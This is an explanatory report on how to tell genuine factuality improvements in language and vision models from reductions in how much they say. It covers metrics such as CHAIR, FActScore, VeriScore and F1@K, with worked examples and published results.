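# Separating Real Accuracy Gains from Models Saying Less

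## How a model can score as more accurate by saying less

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Some of what it writes is false, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but untrue statements. To produce a factuality score, a grader (a person or a second model) compares the output with a source of truth and counts what is right and wrong. Researchers use these scores to judge interventions, which are changes meant to make a model more truthful, such as further training, steering (adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs), a different rule for choosing the next word, or a new prompt.

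For anything longer than a one-word answer, the grader first splits the text into claims. A claim is one statement that a reader can check as true or false on its own, so "the bridge opened in 1932 and is made of steel" contains two. The evidence for a claim is the image if the text is a caption, the document if it is a summary, and whatever the model learned in training if it is an answer from memory. Grounding is how much what a model says depends on that evidence. A caption that mentions a dog is grounded if the model mentions it because the picture shows one, but not if the model mentions it only because parks usually have dogs. Most interventions aim to improve grounding, but a factuality score measures only the falsehoods left in the text, and a model can leave fewer of those without using its evidence any better.

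Precision is the share of an output's claims that are correct. Recall is the share of the relevant facts or objects that the output mentions. *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) calls these accuracy and quantity, and illustrates them with a witness who recalls three of the five people present at an event. The witness has 60% recall and 100% precision. If the witness adds a fourth name and gets it wrong, precision drops to 75% and recall stays at 60%. A witness who named only one person, correctly, would also have 100% precision.

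Abstention is declining to answer, for example with "I don't know". A hedge is wording that lowers the stated confidence of a claim without withdrawing it. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, quote a model's reasoning about an award in which the wording changes from "maybe in 2005" to "fairly sure", although the date stays the same and is wrong.

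Studies calculate "hallucination rate" using different denominators. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of code-writing models that invent the names of software packages, reports both the share of all package mentions that are invented and the share of all responses with at least one invented package. A refusal mentions no packages, so it lowers the rate per response but does not change the rate per mention. Refusals ranged from 1.27% of responses for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 31.51% for GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning effort, enough to distort comparisons of the rate per response.

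### A worked example

Suppose a model answers a question with 20 claims, 12 true and 8 false, when 24 facts would have been relevant. Three interventions change the answer in different ways.

| Version | True claims | False claims | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12 | 8 | 60% | 50% |
| A: corrects errors | 16 | 4 | 80% | 67% |
| B: drops only false claims | 12 | 3 | 80% | 50% |
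| C: stops early | 8 | 2 | 80% | 33% |

The interventions tie on precision, but A adds four true claims to the original twelve, B keeps all twelve, and C loses four, or a third. Counting false claims per answer would be misleading here because it would rank C first and A last.

Published results rarely match a single row this neatly. A chart in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), titled *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives both the share of claims that are incorrect and the number of correct claims per response. Between o3 and its successor gpt-5-thinking, the incorrect share fell from 12.7% to 4.5%, while correct claims fell from 7.7 to 7.2. If the shares pool all claims together, false claims fell from roughly 1.1 per response to 0.3. The newer model therefore made about 6% fewer true claims and 70% fewer false ones, which puts it much nearer to B than to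 C. The change from GPT-4o to its successor gpt-5-main was less favorable, with the incorrect share falling from 12.9% to 9.6% and correct claims from 6.8 to 5.9.

### Three reasons a score can rise

Intervention A gives the model more knowledge or improves its use of evidence, so it produces true answers where it used to produce false ones. Answering ability is how often a model's answers are right, apart from the effect of which ones it withholds.

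Intervention B leaves the model's answers unchanged and improves the choice of which ones to withhold. This is a real gain even though the output is shorter. If five of the baseline's twenty claims were removed at random, all five would be false only about once in 277 tries, so B must use information about which claims are wrong. The reader loses no true claims and has fewer errors to catch. A model's distinguishing ability is how well it withholds its wrong answers rather than its right ones.

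Intervention C need not involve either ability. A user can make almost any model more cautious with a prompt or a confidence threshold. Each setting gives a pair of numbers, how much the model says and how much of that is wrong. The pairs a model can reach form its trade-off curve, and the pair at its current setting is its operating point. C may just be the old model at a more cautious operating point on the same curve.

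Koriat and Goldsmith described the same split in human recall before language models existed. In their account, a person retrieves a best candidate answer, estimates the chance that it is right, and reports it only if that chance clears a threshold. The person sets the threshold by weighing the reward for a right answer against the penalty for a wrong one. They then simulated a person whose candidates are right half the time. With well-calibrated estimates, a higher threshold raised precision and lowered recall. When the estimates were unrelated to the truth, withholding more answers lowered recall but left precision at 50%. In their earlier experiments with real people, the second of two gains in precision came with a larger loss of recall. Letting people skip questions raised precision by 19 points and lowered recall by an insignificant 3 points. A harsher incentive, under which a single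 error forfeited all winnings, raised precision by another 15 points but lowered recall by another 13.

Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, sometimes writes words when nobody is speaking. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) examines a version that other developers had trained further on recordings without speech. The extra training reduced the failure rate on non-speech audio from 89.9% to 9.3%, but it also reduced the share of phrases the model recovered from real speech from 69.8% to 41.1%. The paper concludes that the training made the model less likely to output text in general and did not teach it to detect silence.

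A model can also shift toward answering more often. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without outside sources. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower. The model is probably just more willing to answer, so counting only its errors or only its correct answers would give a misleading picture of how much its knowledge has changed.

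### The central test

To tell whether a model is more accurate or just says less, an experimenter needs to know whether the baseline could reach the same score if it were made to say equally little. This requires a matched comparison, in which the experimenter makes both systems say or answer the same amount before comparing their errors.

In the worked example, suppose the baseline's errors are concentrated in the second half, with eight true claims among the first ten, two among the next five and two among the last five. If we cut the baseline off after ten claims, it has 80% precision and matches C. If we cut it off after fifteen, it has ten true claims, or 67% precision, compared with B's 80%. A makes twenty claims, so we compare it with the full baseline, which has 60% precision. A and B pass the test, and C fails it.

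In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) ran this test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model that describes images, and on public versions of it trained to hallucinate less. Lee raised the base model's tendency to end its caption until it named the same share of the objects present as each trained version did. The comparison used the share of object mentions that were wrong, which is the main rate in CHAIR, a standard score for invented objects in captions. One trained version, RLAIF-V, had lowered this rate from 14.4% to 3.4%. Stopping the base model early lowered it to about 7.6%, which reproduced about 61% of the improvement and left about 4 percentage points that early stopping did not account for. Across three trained versions and two sets of 500 photographs, early stopping reproduced between 58% and 86% of the gain.

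Some gains remain almost as large when the true content is held fixed. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares its own training method with one that relies on a language model as judge, again on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and keeps only the 442 images for which both versions named exactly the same real objects. On those images, 31.7% of descriptions included an invented object with the judge-based method, compared with 15.8% with the new one. This comparison matches intervention B almost exactly.

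In question answering, two models say equally little when they answer the same share of questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical models. The first answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Over all questions, the first is wrong 0.05% of the time and the second 8%. But the second might also reach 99% if it kept only its most confident 5%, and until someone checks this, the two error rates don't show which model abstains better. The paper also points out that withholding answers at random lowers this kind of error rate without improving any of the decisions.

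The test's weakness is that its result depends on how the experimenter makes the baseline say less. Stopping early is a cruder method than dropping the claims in which the model has least confidence. Lee notes that a prompt for short answers did better than the early-stopping curve. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that one model's learned advantage in choosing what to withhold shrank as they gave the untrained baseline better estimates of its own confidence, and vanished on average with the best estimate. A failed test is therefore strong evidence against an intervention, while a pass means only that the gain beat the particular control used.

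### Ways of saying less

A model can say less in at least six ways, and not all of them make the text shorter.

- It can stop early, which helps the score because invented objects turn up more often late in a caption.
- It can drop claims from within an answer that stays just as long: RLAIF-V wrote slightly longer captions than its base model while naming 2.2 kinds of object instead of 3.2.
- It can decline to answer at all.
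- It can hedge, so that a lenient grader no longer counts a false claim as an error.
- It can be vague, and answer "in the 1990s" where the question asked for a year, much as people do when, in the words of *The strategic regulation of memory reporting*, they choose "a level of generality where they are unlikely to be wrong".
- It can copy its source word for word, which is nearly always faithful and may do none of the work that the user asked for.

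In practice, even careful dropping is messier than intervention B. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which studies systems that answer from retrieved documents, describes a claim that combined an unsupported date with a correct prison term. Deleting the claim removed both, while methods that could also rewrite claims kept the prison term.

These habits account for a good deal of reported progress. Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, warned early that a model could learn to hallucinate less just by being more concise and arguably less useful. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, later tested six methods on three image-reading models of 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, and called the pattern "risk suppression". In their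 plotted results for one model, LLaVA-NeXT, no method both lowered hallucination and raised recall, although two lowered hallucination without losing recall on one of the benchmarks. In question answering, models can also hallucinate less by declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues found that when longer reasoning made Grok-3 mini hallucinate less on short factual questions, 93.1% of the answers that stopped being wrong had become abstentions rather than correct answers.

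### When silence is what the user wants

Saying less can still be the right choice. Suppose a true claim adds one unit of value for the reader and a false one subtracts *k* units. A claim with probability *p* of being true is then worth making when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). That threshold is 50% if a false claim does as much harm as a true one does good, and 90% if it does nine times as much. Stopping early removed six false claims and four true ones from C, which benefits any reader for whom a false claim does more than two thirds as much harm as a true one does good. But the baseline could have provided the same benefit by stopping early, so C is not evidence of a more capable model.

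OpenAI gives figures for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini abstained on 1% of them, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The newer model got two percentage points fewer right but 49 points fewer wrong, so only a user who hardly minded being misled would prefer o4-mini. The case for abstaining is stronger still for agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, because an agent acts on its answers. *Jais 3* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centred models, makes this argument and measures a model's knowledge separately from how it responds when it lacks that knowledge.

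Caution harms users when the model also withholds things it had right. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests knowledge about people, places and other entities, reports that GPT-oss-20B declined to answer 55.93% of questions and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.40%, and describes these rates as severe enough to limit a model's usefulness. Users who get an open refusal at least know to look elsewhere, but someone who relies on a caption because they cannot see the picture has no way to notice the missing bicycle. Often the model could have mentioned the missing object. In Lee's main experiment, the base model's captions named nearly half of the objects that the three trained versions left out when captioning the same images.

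## Object hallucination scores for image captions

Most of the caption results above use CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced it because existing scores, which compared a caption's wording with human-written captions, were sometimes higher for a caption with an invented object. In the paper's first example, a photograph of a woman on the phone, one model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", although there is no bench. Another wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone". The first caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, one of the wording-based scores, and the second scored 0.54.

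CHAIR ignores a caption's wording and looks only for mentions of 80 kinds of everyday object. The 80 kinds come from COCO, a large collection of photographs in which annotators outlined and labeled the objects.

1. Split the caption into words and make the plurals singular.
2. Map each object word to one of the 80 categories with a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. Two-word names need care, because a "hot dog" is not a dog.
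3. Compare the result with the objects in the picture, meaning those that annotators outlined plus those that people named in their own captions of it.

The third step needs both the annotators' object outlines and the human-written captions, because CHAIR would count some true mentions as false if it used only one. Annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and the captions leave out many objects that are plainly in the image.

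Two rates follow:

CHAIRᵢ = false object mentions ÷ all object mentions

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one false object ÷ all captions

The first caption mentions a person, a cell phone and a bench, and one of these three mentions is false. Neither of the second caption's two mentions is false. For the pair, CHAIRᵢ is 1/5, or 20%, and CHAIRₛ is 1/2, or 50%. The rest of this report refers to CHAIRᵢ as the per-mention rate and CHAIRₛ as the per-caption rate.

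### Why the per-caption rate rises with length

If each object mention has a probability *p* of being correct, independently of the others, a caption with *n* mentions has a probability of 1 − *p*ⁿ of containing at least one false object. When *p* is 90%, that probability is 19% for two mentions, 41% for five and 65% for ten. A model could cut its per-caption rate from 65% to 41% just by naming half as many objects, with no change in precision.

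This mattered less in 2018, when captions were a single sentence and, on the main test set, between 7.4% and 17.7% of them contained a false object. Current models write paragraphs. LLaVA-1.5-7B, the small open model used in most of these studies, writes about 100 words when asked for a detailed description, and around half of its captions contain a false object.

GACD, a method from *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), provides a natural test of the formula. It is designed to increase the image's influence on each word. It also ends the caption after a sentence if the image's share of the influence on the next word falls below a threshold. Raising that threshold from 8% to 9% on LLaVA-1.5 left the per-mention rate at 10.2% but lowered the per-caption rate from 36.6% to 31.4%. Captions became 15% shorter, and recall fell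 from 75.2% to 70.8%. The formula gives those two per-caption rates when captions contain about 4.2 and 3.5 mentions, a drop of 17%, which is close to the cut in length.

### Recall, F1, length and AMBER

The usual remedy is to report object recall next to CHAIR. Many papers also combine recall (*R*) with precision (*P* = 1 − CHAIRᵢ) into a single number, F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Suppose the photograph of the woman also shows a handbag and a car, so four objects count.

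| Caption mentions | Per-mention rate | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, phone, bench | 33% | 50% | 57% |
| Woman, phone | 0% | 50% | 67% |
| Woman | 0% | 25% | 40% |

The last two captions have the same CHAIR score but different recall. Their F1 scores also differ, but F1 can stay the same when a model's precision rises and its recall falls, so it can't replace separate precision and recall scores.

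Caption length is the easiest check of whether a model is saying less, but also the least reliable. PAI is a method that increases a model's attention weights on the image, which set how much the image counts toward each next word. Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *FADE* that with PAI, LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions grew slightly longer, from 101.2 to 107.6, while its recall fell from 80.6% to 74.8%.

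AMBER, a benchmark with 1,004 images, includes a measure of recall. *Attention Reallocation* (Tu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives its four measures for captions. CHAIR is the per-mention hallucination rate, Hal is the per-caption rate, and Cover is recall. Cog is the share of object mentions that are false and also appear on a list of things people would be likely to imagine in the scene.

AMBER's overall score does not include caption recall (Cover). In Wang and colleagues' results, the overall score equals the average of the F1 for separate yes/no questions about the images and 100 minus the per-mention rate. In one of their comparisons, training InstructBLIP, another small open model, with RLAIF-V lowered Cover from 52.2% to 47.7% and left the yes/no F1 unchanged. The overall score still rose from 86.5 to 87.1 because the per-mention rate dropped.

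### What a list of objects misses

Suppose a caption describes "a red bus to the left of two dogs" when the bus is blue, on the right, and next to three dogs. CHAIR counts two correct mentions and no errors. An invented lighthouse would not count as an error either, since lighthouses are not among the 80 categories, and mentioning a real one would not raise recall. A model could stop mentioning colors, positions and numbers without changing its CHAIR score or its object recall. AMBER's yes/no questions cover attributes, numbers and relations, but a model's answers to them may differ from what it writes unprompted.

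*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead measures which questions can be answered from a caption. The team used several models to help write 33,027 multiple-choice questions, about 50 for each of 657 images, including ordinary photographs, documents, shopping pages and scenes for robots. They discarded questions that a language model could answer without the image. To score a captioning model, they give its caption to a second language model, which must answer the questions from the caption alone.

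A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. Except on yes/no questions, the second model can also choose "Cannot answer from the caption", which earns 1/*K* + 0.05 points, where *K* is the number of real options. With four options that is 0.30, slightly more than the 0.25 that a random guess earns on average. Yang and colleagues say the rule favors precision, since a caption that omits a detail scores higher than one that gets it wrong. But the preference is mild, because on a four-option question, adding a detail raises the expected score whenever the detail is more than 30% likely to be right. A reader who minds a false claim as much as they value a true one would want it to be at least 50% likely.

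The results suggest that captions lose a lot of the information in an image. Strong proprietary models scored 9.2 to 16.4 points lower when questions had to be answered from their captions instead of the image, and open models scored 11 to 32.4 points lower. Two models within about 1% of each other on ordinary image questions could be up to 32% apart on CaptionQA. The benchmark doesn't penalize a false detail that none of its questions touches, and its scores depend on the model that reads the captions. When given no caption, the model that Yang and colleagues chose declined to answer in only about 93% of cases.

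### The trade-off in published results

Guo and colleagues compared five methods with plain decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next word. Their method, FADE, weakens the part of the network they identify as the source of habitual word associations. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with F1 calculated from the per-mention rate and recall.

| Method | Per-caption rate | Per-mention rate | Recall | F1 |
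|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain decoding | 49.8% | 14.8% | 80.6% | 82.8% |
| FADE | 46.6% | 14.1% | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| PAI | 35.6% | 9.8% | 74.8% | 81.8% |
| VISTA | 19.2% | 6.5% | 62.6% | 75.0% |
| VCD | 58.6% | 16.5% | 82.1% | 82.8% |
| DAMO | 56.6% | 16.7% | 81.6% | 82.4% |

VISTA, a steering method, has clearly the lowest score on both CHAIR rates, but it also loses 18 points of recall and has the lowest F1. No method improves on the F1 of plain decoding. The three methods that lower hallucination also lower recall, and two others raise both. This is roughly what we would expect if the methods mostly moved the model along its existing trade-off curve between hallucination and recall.

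Guo and colleagues reported neither recall nor caption length for newer models. On Qwen3-VL-8B, VCD cut the per-caption rate from 57.4% to 26.6%, but the per-mention rate only from 10.3% to 8.0%. Under the 1 − *p*ⁿ formula, those figures imply that the number of mentions fell from about eight to under four. The same calculation for VISTA on LLaVA-1.5 implies a quarter fewer mentions, which can be checked against recall, which fell by 22%. So VCD probably made Qwen3-VL name far fewer objects, but confirming that would require its recall.

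Comparisons between papers are even riskier. PAI's per-caption rate on LLaVA-1.5 is 24.8% in Wang and colleagues' supplement, 29.6% in Tu and colleagues' results and 35.6% in the table above. Guo and colleagues report their most striking gain on InstructBLIP, where FADE cut the per-mention rate from 38.5% to 14.0%. But Wang and colleagues measured 16.5% for the same model without intervention, at almost the same recall and length, so much of that gain may come from an unusually high baseline.

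Wang and colleagues report how early stopping affects the scores of their own method, GACD. With a threshold of 12%, GACD had a per-caption hallucination rate of 23.5%, slightly better than two rival methods whose published results omitted recall. Its recall was 55.0%, compared with 78.6% for the unmodified model. Wang and colleagues warn that without recall and length, "lower CHAIR values may simply reflect shorter, less informative responses".

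They also tested GACD's components separately at its normal threshold of 7%. The components that strengthen the image's influence lowered LLaVA-1.5's per-mention rate from 13.4% to 11.3% and raised recall slightly, from 78.6% to 79.4%. Early stopping then lowered the per-mention rate by only another 0.4 points and cost 2.1 points of recall. On the per-caption rate, though, early stopping accounted for 5.2 of the 7.8 points gained. A reader who saw only that rate would credit most of the improvement to the component that makes the model say less. (The supplement also says that early stopping fired on just 8.7% of captions and barely shortened them, which is hard to square with these figures.)

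Precision can rise without recall falling. *Visual Attention Never Fades* (Jung, Lee et al., 2025) found that PAI raised LLaVA-1.5's precision from 84.7% to 90.6% but lowered its recall from 79.5% to 72.4%. The paper attributes the loss to strengthening attention to the whole image, which keeps attention fixed on the same places, so the caption covers fewer things. Its alternative, SPARC, strengthens attention only to the parts of the image where attention has just risen. SPARC raised precision to 87.7% and recall to 80.0%. The gain in recall is only half a point, but raising precision by three points without lowering recall is a real improvement. Human judges who compared 100 captions also preferred SPARC to the unmodified model on both precision and recall.

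### Matching on CHAIR, then on F1

Methods with adjustable strength are easier to compare well, because the experimenter can match one to another method on one measure and then compare them on the other. Tu and colleagues did this with AttnReal, matching on each measure in turn. As a caption grows, a model's attention shifts toward its own earlier words. AttnReal takes some of that attention from the words that receive the most and spreads it evenly over the image.

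AttnReal was tested at two strengths. The first was chosen so that its CHAIR rates were close to those of the best rival, which was PAI on LLaVA-1.5-7B with plain decoding. There, AttnReal had a per-mention rate of 7.0% and an F1 of 78.3%, compared with 7.3% and 76.0% for PAI. The second strength was higher, chosen so that AttnReal's F1 was about the same as the best F1 among the other methods, the unmodified model's 77.1%. At that strength, AttnReal had a per-mention rate of 5.3% and a per-caption rate of 23.0%, compared with 14.3% and 47.0% for the unmodified model.

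The comparison at equal CHAIR is more informative than the one at equal F1, because two systems with the same F1 can say different amounts. If F1 combines recall with the per-mention rate in the usual way, AttnReal's recall at equal CHAIR was about 68% and PAI's about 64%, so AttnReal named more real objects at the same error rate. By the same calculation, recall was about 70% for the unmodified model and 65% for AttnReal at the stronger setting, so part of AttnReal's lower hallucination still comes from naming fewer objects.

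The test was also somewhat uneven, since Tu and colleagues tuned AttnReal's strength for each comparison but ran its rivals at their default settings. Even so, AttnReal did not always score best. On the older MiniGPT-4, when the model picked words partly at random, PAI had a lower per-caption rate (23.2%) and a higher F1 (70.9%) than AttnReal at either setting.

### Is a cautious caption worth it?

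Some researchers defend lower recall as a worthwhile trade-off. In *Less is More*, Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) trained models to end their captions sooner and called the result "a beneficial compromise", since the model guesses less. Some evidence from readers supports this view. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a captioning contest whose judges cared more about correctness than detail, and a study of visually impaired people in which some preferred correct captions and others preferred complete ones.

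A model ends its text by producing a special end marker. Ordinary training makes this marker less likely wherever the example caption continues. Yue and colleagues argue that example captions often contain more detail than the model can make out, so this training teaches it to keep writing past what it can recognize. They leave the end marker out of the training calculation wherever the example continues. The model still learns to stop where examples stop, but training no longer makes the end marker less likely elsewhere.

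On LLaVA-1.5-7B, a short round of this training cut the per-caption rate from 50.0% to 40.2% and the per-mention rate from 15.4% to 12.3%. Recall fell by 1.4 points, from 77.1% to 75.7%. It fell by 2.0 points on the 13-billion-parameter version and by 7.7 points on the original LLaVA. Yue and colleagues also counted the objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned before the training but not after. Of these, 244 (72%) were false and 93 were real.

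Published figures allow a rough test of whether avoiding false objects is worth losing some real ones. Recall gives the number of real objects mentioned for every 100 in the pictures, and multiplying it by CHAIRᵢ/(1 − CHAIRᵢ) gives the approximate number of false ones. Dividing the real objects lost by the false ones avoided gives the break-even point, which is how many times greater the harm from a false object must be than the benefit from a real one for the trade to break even. The table covers LLaVA-1.5-7B except where it names another model.

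| Intervention | Real objects lost | False objects avoided | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC (Jung and colleagues) | none (0.5 gained) | 3.2 | none |
| GACD without early stopping (Wang and colleagues) | none (0.8 gained) | 2.0 | none |
| Training to stop sooner (Yue and colleagues) | 1.4 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| The same, original LLaVA | 7.7 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
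| PAI (Guo and colleagues) | 5.8 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| VISTA (Guo and colleagues) | 18.0 | 9.6 | 1.9 |
| GACD, 12% threshold (Wang and colleagues) | 23.6 | 8.3 | 2.8 |

These break-even points are probably too high, because captions tend to repeat real objects more than false ones, so the per-mention rate understates the number of different false objects. Using Yue and colleagues' direct counts for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the break-even is 0.2 to 0.3 instead of 0.4. Even if we halve every figure, the case for cautious captions is much stronger for some interventions than for others. Almost any reader would accept the trade on LLaVA-1.5-7B, but the same training on the original LLaVA suits only readers who mind a false object more than twice as much as they value a real one.

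A model can also make a worthwhile trade without getting better at recognizing objects. On POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture, LLaVA-1.5-7B had an F1 of 85.9% before Yue and colleagues' training and 86.0% after it. The training instead improved its choice of when to end a caption. That choice seems to depend on the image, since adding noise to the picture made the original model more likely to stop and attaching a second picture made it less likely. For the same reduction in false objects, the trained model also lost less recall than the original did when Yue and colleagues simply cut its captions short.

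## Precision and recall of claims in long answers

CHAIR works because COCO supplies a fixed list of objects. No such list exists for the claims a biography or history answer might contain, so researchers calculate precision by looking up evidence for each claim in the answer. Recall is harder to measure because someone has to decide what the answer should have included.

### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for this kind of scoring in *FActScore*. They asked models for biographies of 183 people and compared every claim with Wikipedia. They scored claims instead of sentences because many sentences are only partly true. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

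1. A language model splits the biography into claims, and a human annotator corrects the list.
2. A second annotator labels each claim as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the request.
3. The biography's score is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims. The model's FActScore is the average over its biographies.

Human annotation cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automated version. A language model splits each biography into claims, and a search program finds relevant passages in Wikipedia. Another language model then uses the passages to label each claim true or false, with no separate label for irrelevant claims. For each of the three models they tested, the best variant of this method came within two points of the human score, although no single variant was best for all three.

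The choice of judge greatly affects the score. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rescored existing biographies, using open models to split them into claims and judge each claim. GPT-4's biographies scored 50.1%, compared with 73.1% and 59.9% under two versions of the original pipeline. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, with correlations above 0.99. Precision figures can therefore be compared only within one pipeline.

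### Refusals and very short answers

FActScore leaves refusals out of the average. Models are less accurate about obscure people. ChatGPT's score, for example, fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became rarer. A model could therefore raise its FActScore just by refusing to write about the rarest subjects. The last column below gives the score with each refusal counted as zero, calculated from Min and colleagues' label counts.

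| Model | Prompts answered | Claims per answer | FActScore | With refusals as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% | 42.3% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| PerplexityAI (with web search) | 90.7% | 40.8 | 71.5% | 64.9% |

Scoring refusals as zero shrinks ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT from 15.8 points to 7.7, so about half of the lead depends on how refusals are scored. Zero is a harsh score, since it treats an honest "I don't know" like a wholly false biography.

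Under the published formula, a biography with one true claim scores 100%. By default, the software lowers the score of any answer with fewer than ten claims, or about two sentences, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. Users can turn this penalty off. The penalty does not distinguish an answer with 15 claims from one with 60.

Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of claims next to the score. Their automated results for another 500 people show why. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored nearly the same in one version of the test, at 73.1% and 71.6%. But GPT-4 made 60.8 claims per biography and ChatGPT made 37.0, so GPT-4 gave about 44 supported claims and ChatGPT about 26.

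### SAFE and VeriScore

Wikipedia covers famous people well and many other subjects badly. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks claims with Google Search instead. A language model extracts the claims using FActScore's instructions, rewrites vague references such as "he" so that each claim makes sense alone, and discards claims it classifies as irrelevant. It then searches for evidence on the remaining claims and judges whether the evidence supports them.

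*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found several problems with SAFE's lists of claims. The lists included opinions and trivia such as "3.2 is a number". One sentence about Longwood House, Napoleon's residence on Saint Helena, became four overlapping claims, the first being that Longwood House is a place. SAFE's relevance check also removed some claims that a search could have settled.

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a specific event or state in the real world. The extracting model works on one sentence at a time but also sees up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns with names. VeriScore then uses each claim as a search query, and a second model reads up to ten results and labels the claim supported or unsupported. Human raters preferred VeriScore's list of claims to the other method's in 93% of 360 judgments. VeriScore also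 extracts far fewer claims from fiction, with 0.03 per sentence in short stories compared with 2.08 in biographies.

A claim marked "unsupported" may still be true. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against the search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and were inconclusive for the other 42%. Some of the inconclusive claims were too general to check, and for others no result confirmed how their parts were connected. A model could therefore raise its precision by leaving out true claims that are hard to find online.

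### F1@K

VeriScore combines precision with an estimate of recall, using a formula from SAFE. Let *S* be the number of supported claims in an answer, *C* its total number of claims, and *K* the number of supported claims expected from a complete answer.

*P* = *S*/*C*

*R* = min(*S*/*K*, 1)

F1@K = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), or 0 if *S* is 0

A model's score is the average over its answers. Suppose one answer has 10 claims, 9 of them supported, and another has 30 claims, 18 of them supported.

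| | Precision | Recall at *K* = 10 | F1@10 | Recall at *K* = 20 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 (9 of 10) | 90% | 90% | 0.90 | 45% | 0.60 |
| Answer 2 (18 of 30) | 60% | 100% | 0.75 | 90% | 0.72 |

The short answer scores higher if we expect ten supported claims (*K* = 10). The long one scores higher at *K* = 20, and the two tie at *K* = 14.

As long as *S* is no greater than *K*, the formula simplifies to 2*S*/(*C* + *K*). An extra claim then raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is greater than *S*/(*C* + *K*), which is half the current F1@K. At *K* = 20, answer 2 would gain from any claim with more than a 36% chance of support, including some that are probably unsupported. F1@K therefore encourages guessing until the answer has *K* supported claims. After that, recall can't rise any further, and another claim helps only if it is more likely to be supported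 than the answer's claims are on average.

### Choosing K

For each type of question, Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models tested. Other researchers choose their own values. *FACTREASONER* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) uses 32 for biographies, 22 for history questions and 23 for passages continuing recent books.

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object that such a target depends on the models under test. Adding a few models that make many claims would raise *K* and lower the other models' recall, even if the other models' answers stayed the same. The median also counts every claim, true or false. An answer of exactly median length has *C* = *K*, so its recall and F1@K both equal its precision, and F1@K adds no information. Marinescu and colleagues' biographies come close to this case. They average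 31 claims, 20 of them supported, with a precision of 62% and a recall of about 63%.

In Min and colleagues' data, the ranking of Alpaca 65B and Vicuna 7B depends on *K*. Alpaca had a precision of 55.6% with an average of 17.1 claims per biography, and Vicuna had 38.9% with 45.6 claims. Those averages imply about 9.5 supported claims per biography for Alpaca and 17.7 for Vicuna. At *K* = 10, Alpaca scores higher, at roughly 0.70 to Vicuna's 0.56. At *K* = 29, the average number of claims in the human-written biographies, Vicuna scores higher, at 0.48 to Alpaca's 0.41.

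In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) call *K* "semi-arbitrary" and add that dividing by it can produce a recall greater than 1. VeriScore's published formula caps recall at 1, so the second criticism doesn't apply to it. But the cap also means that at *K* = 20, an answer with 50 supported claims gets the same recall as an answer with 20.

Chen and colleagues report the number of supported claims, *S*, next to precision. They compare two reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, with similar models that don't, averaging the results over six sets of questions.

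| Model | Precision | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 |

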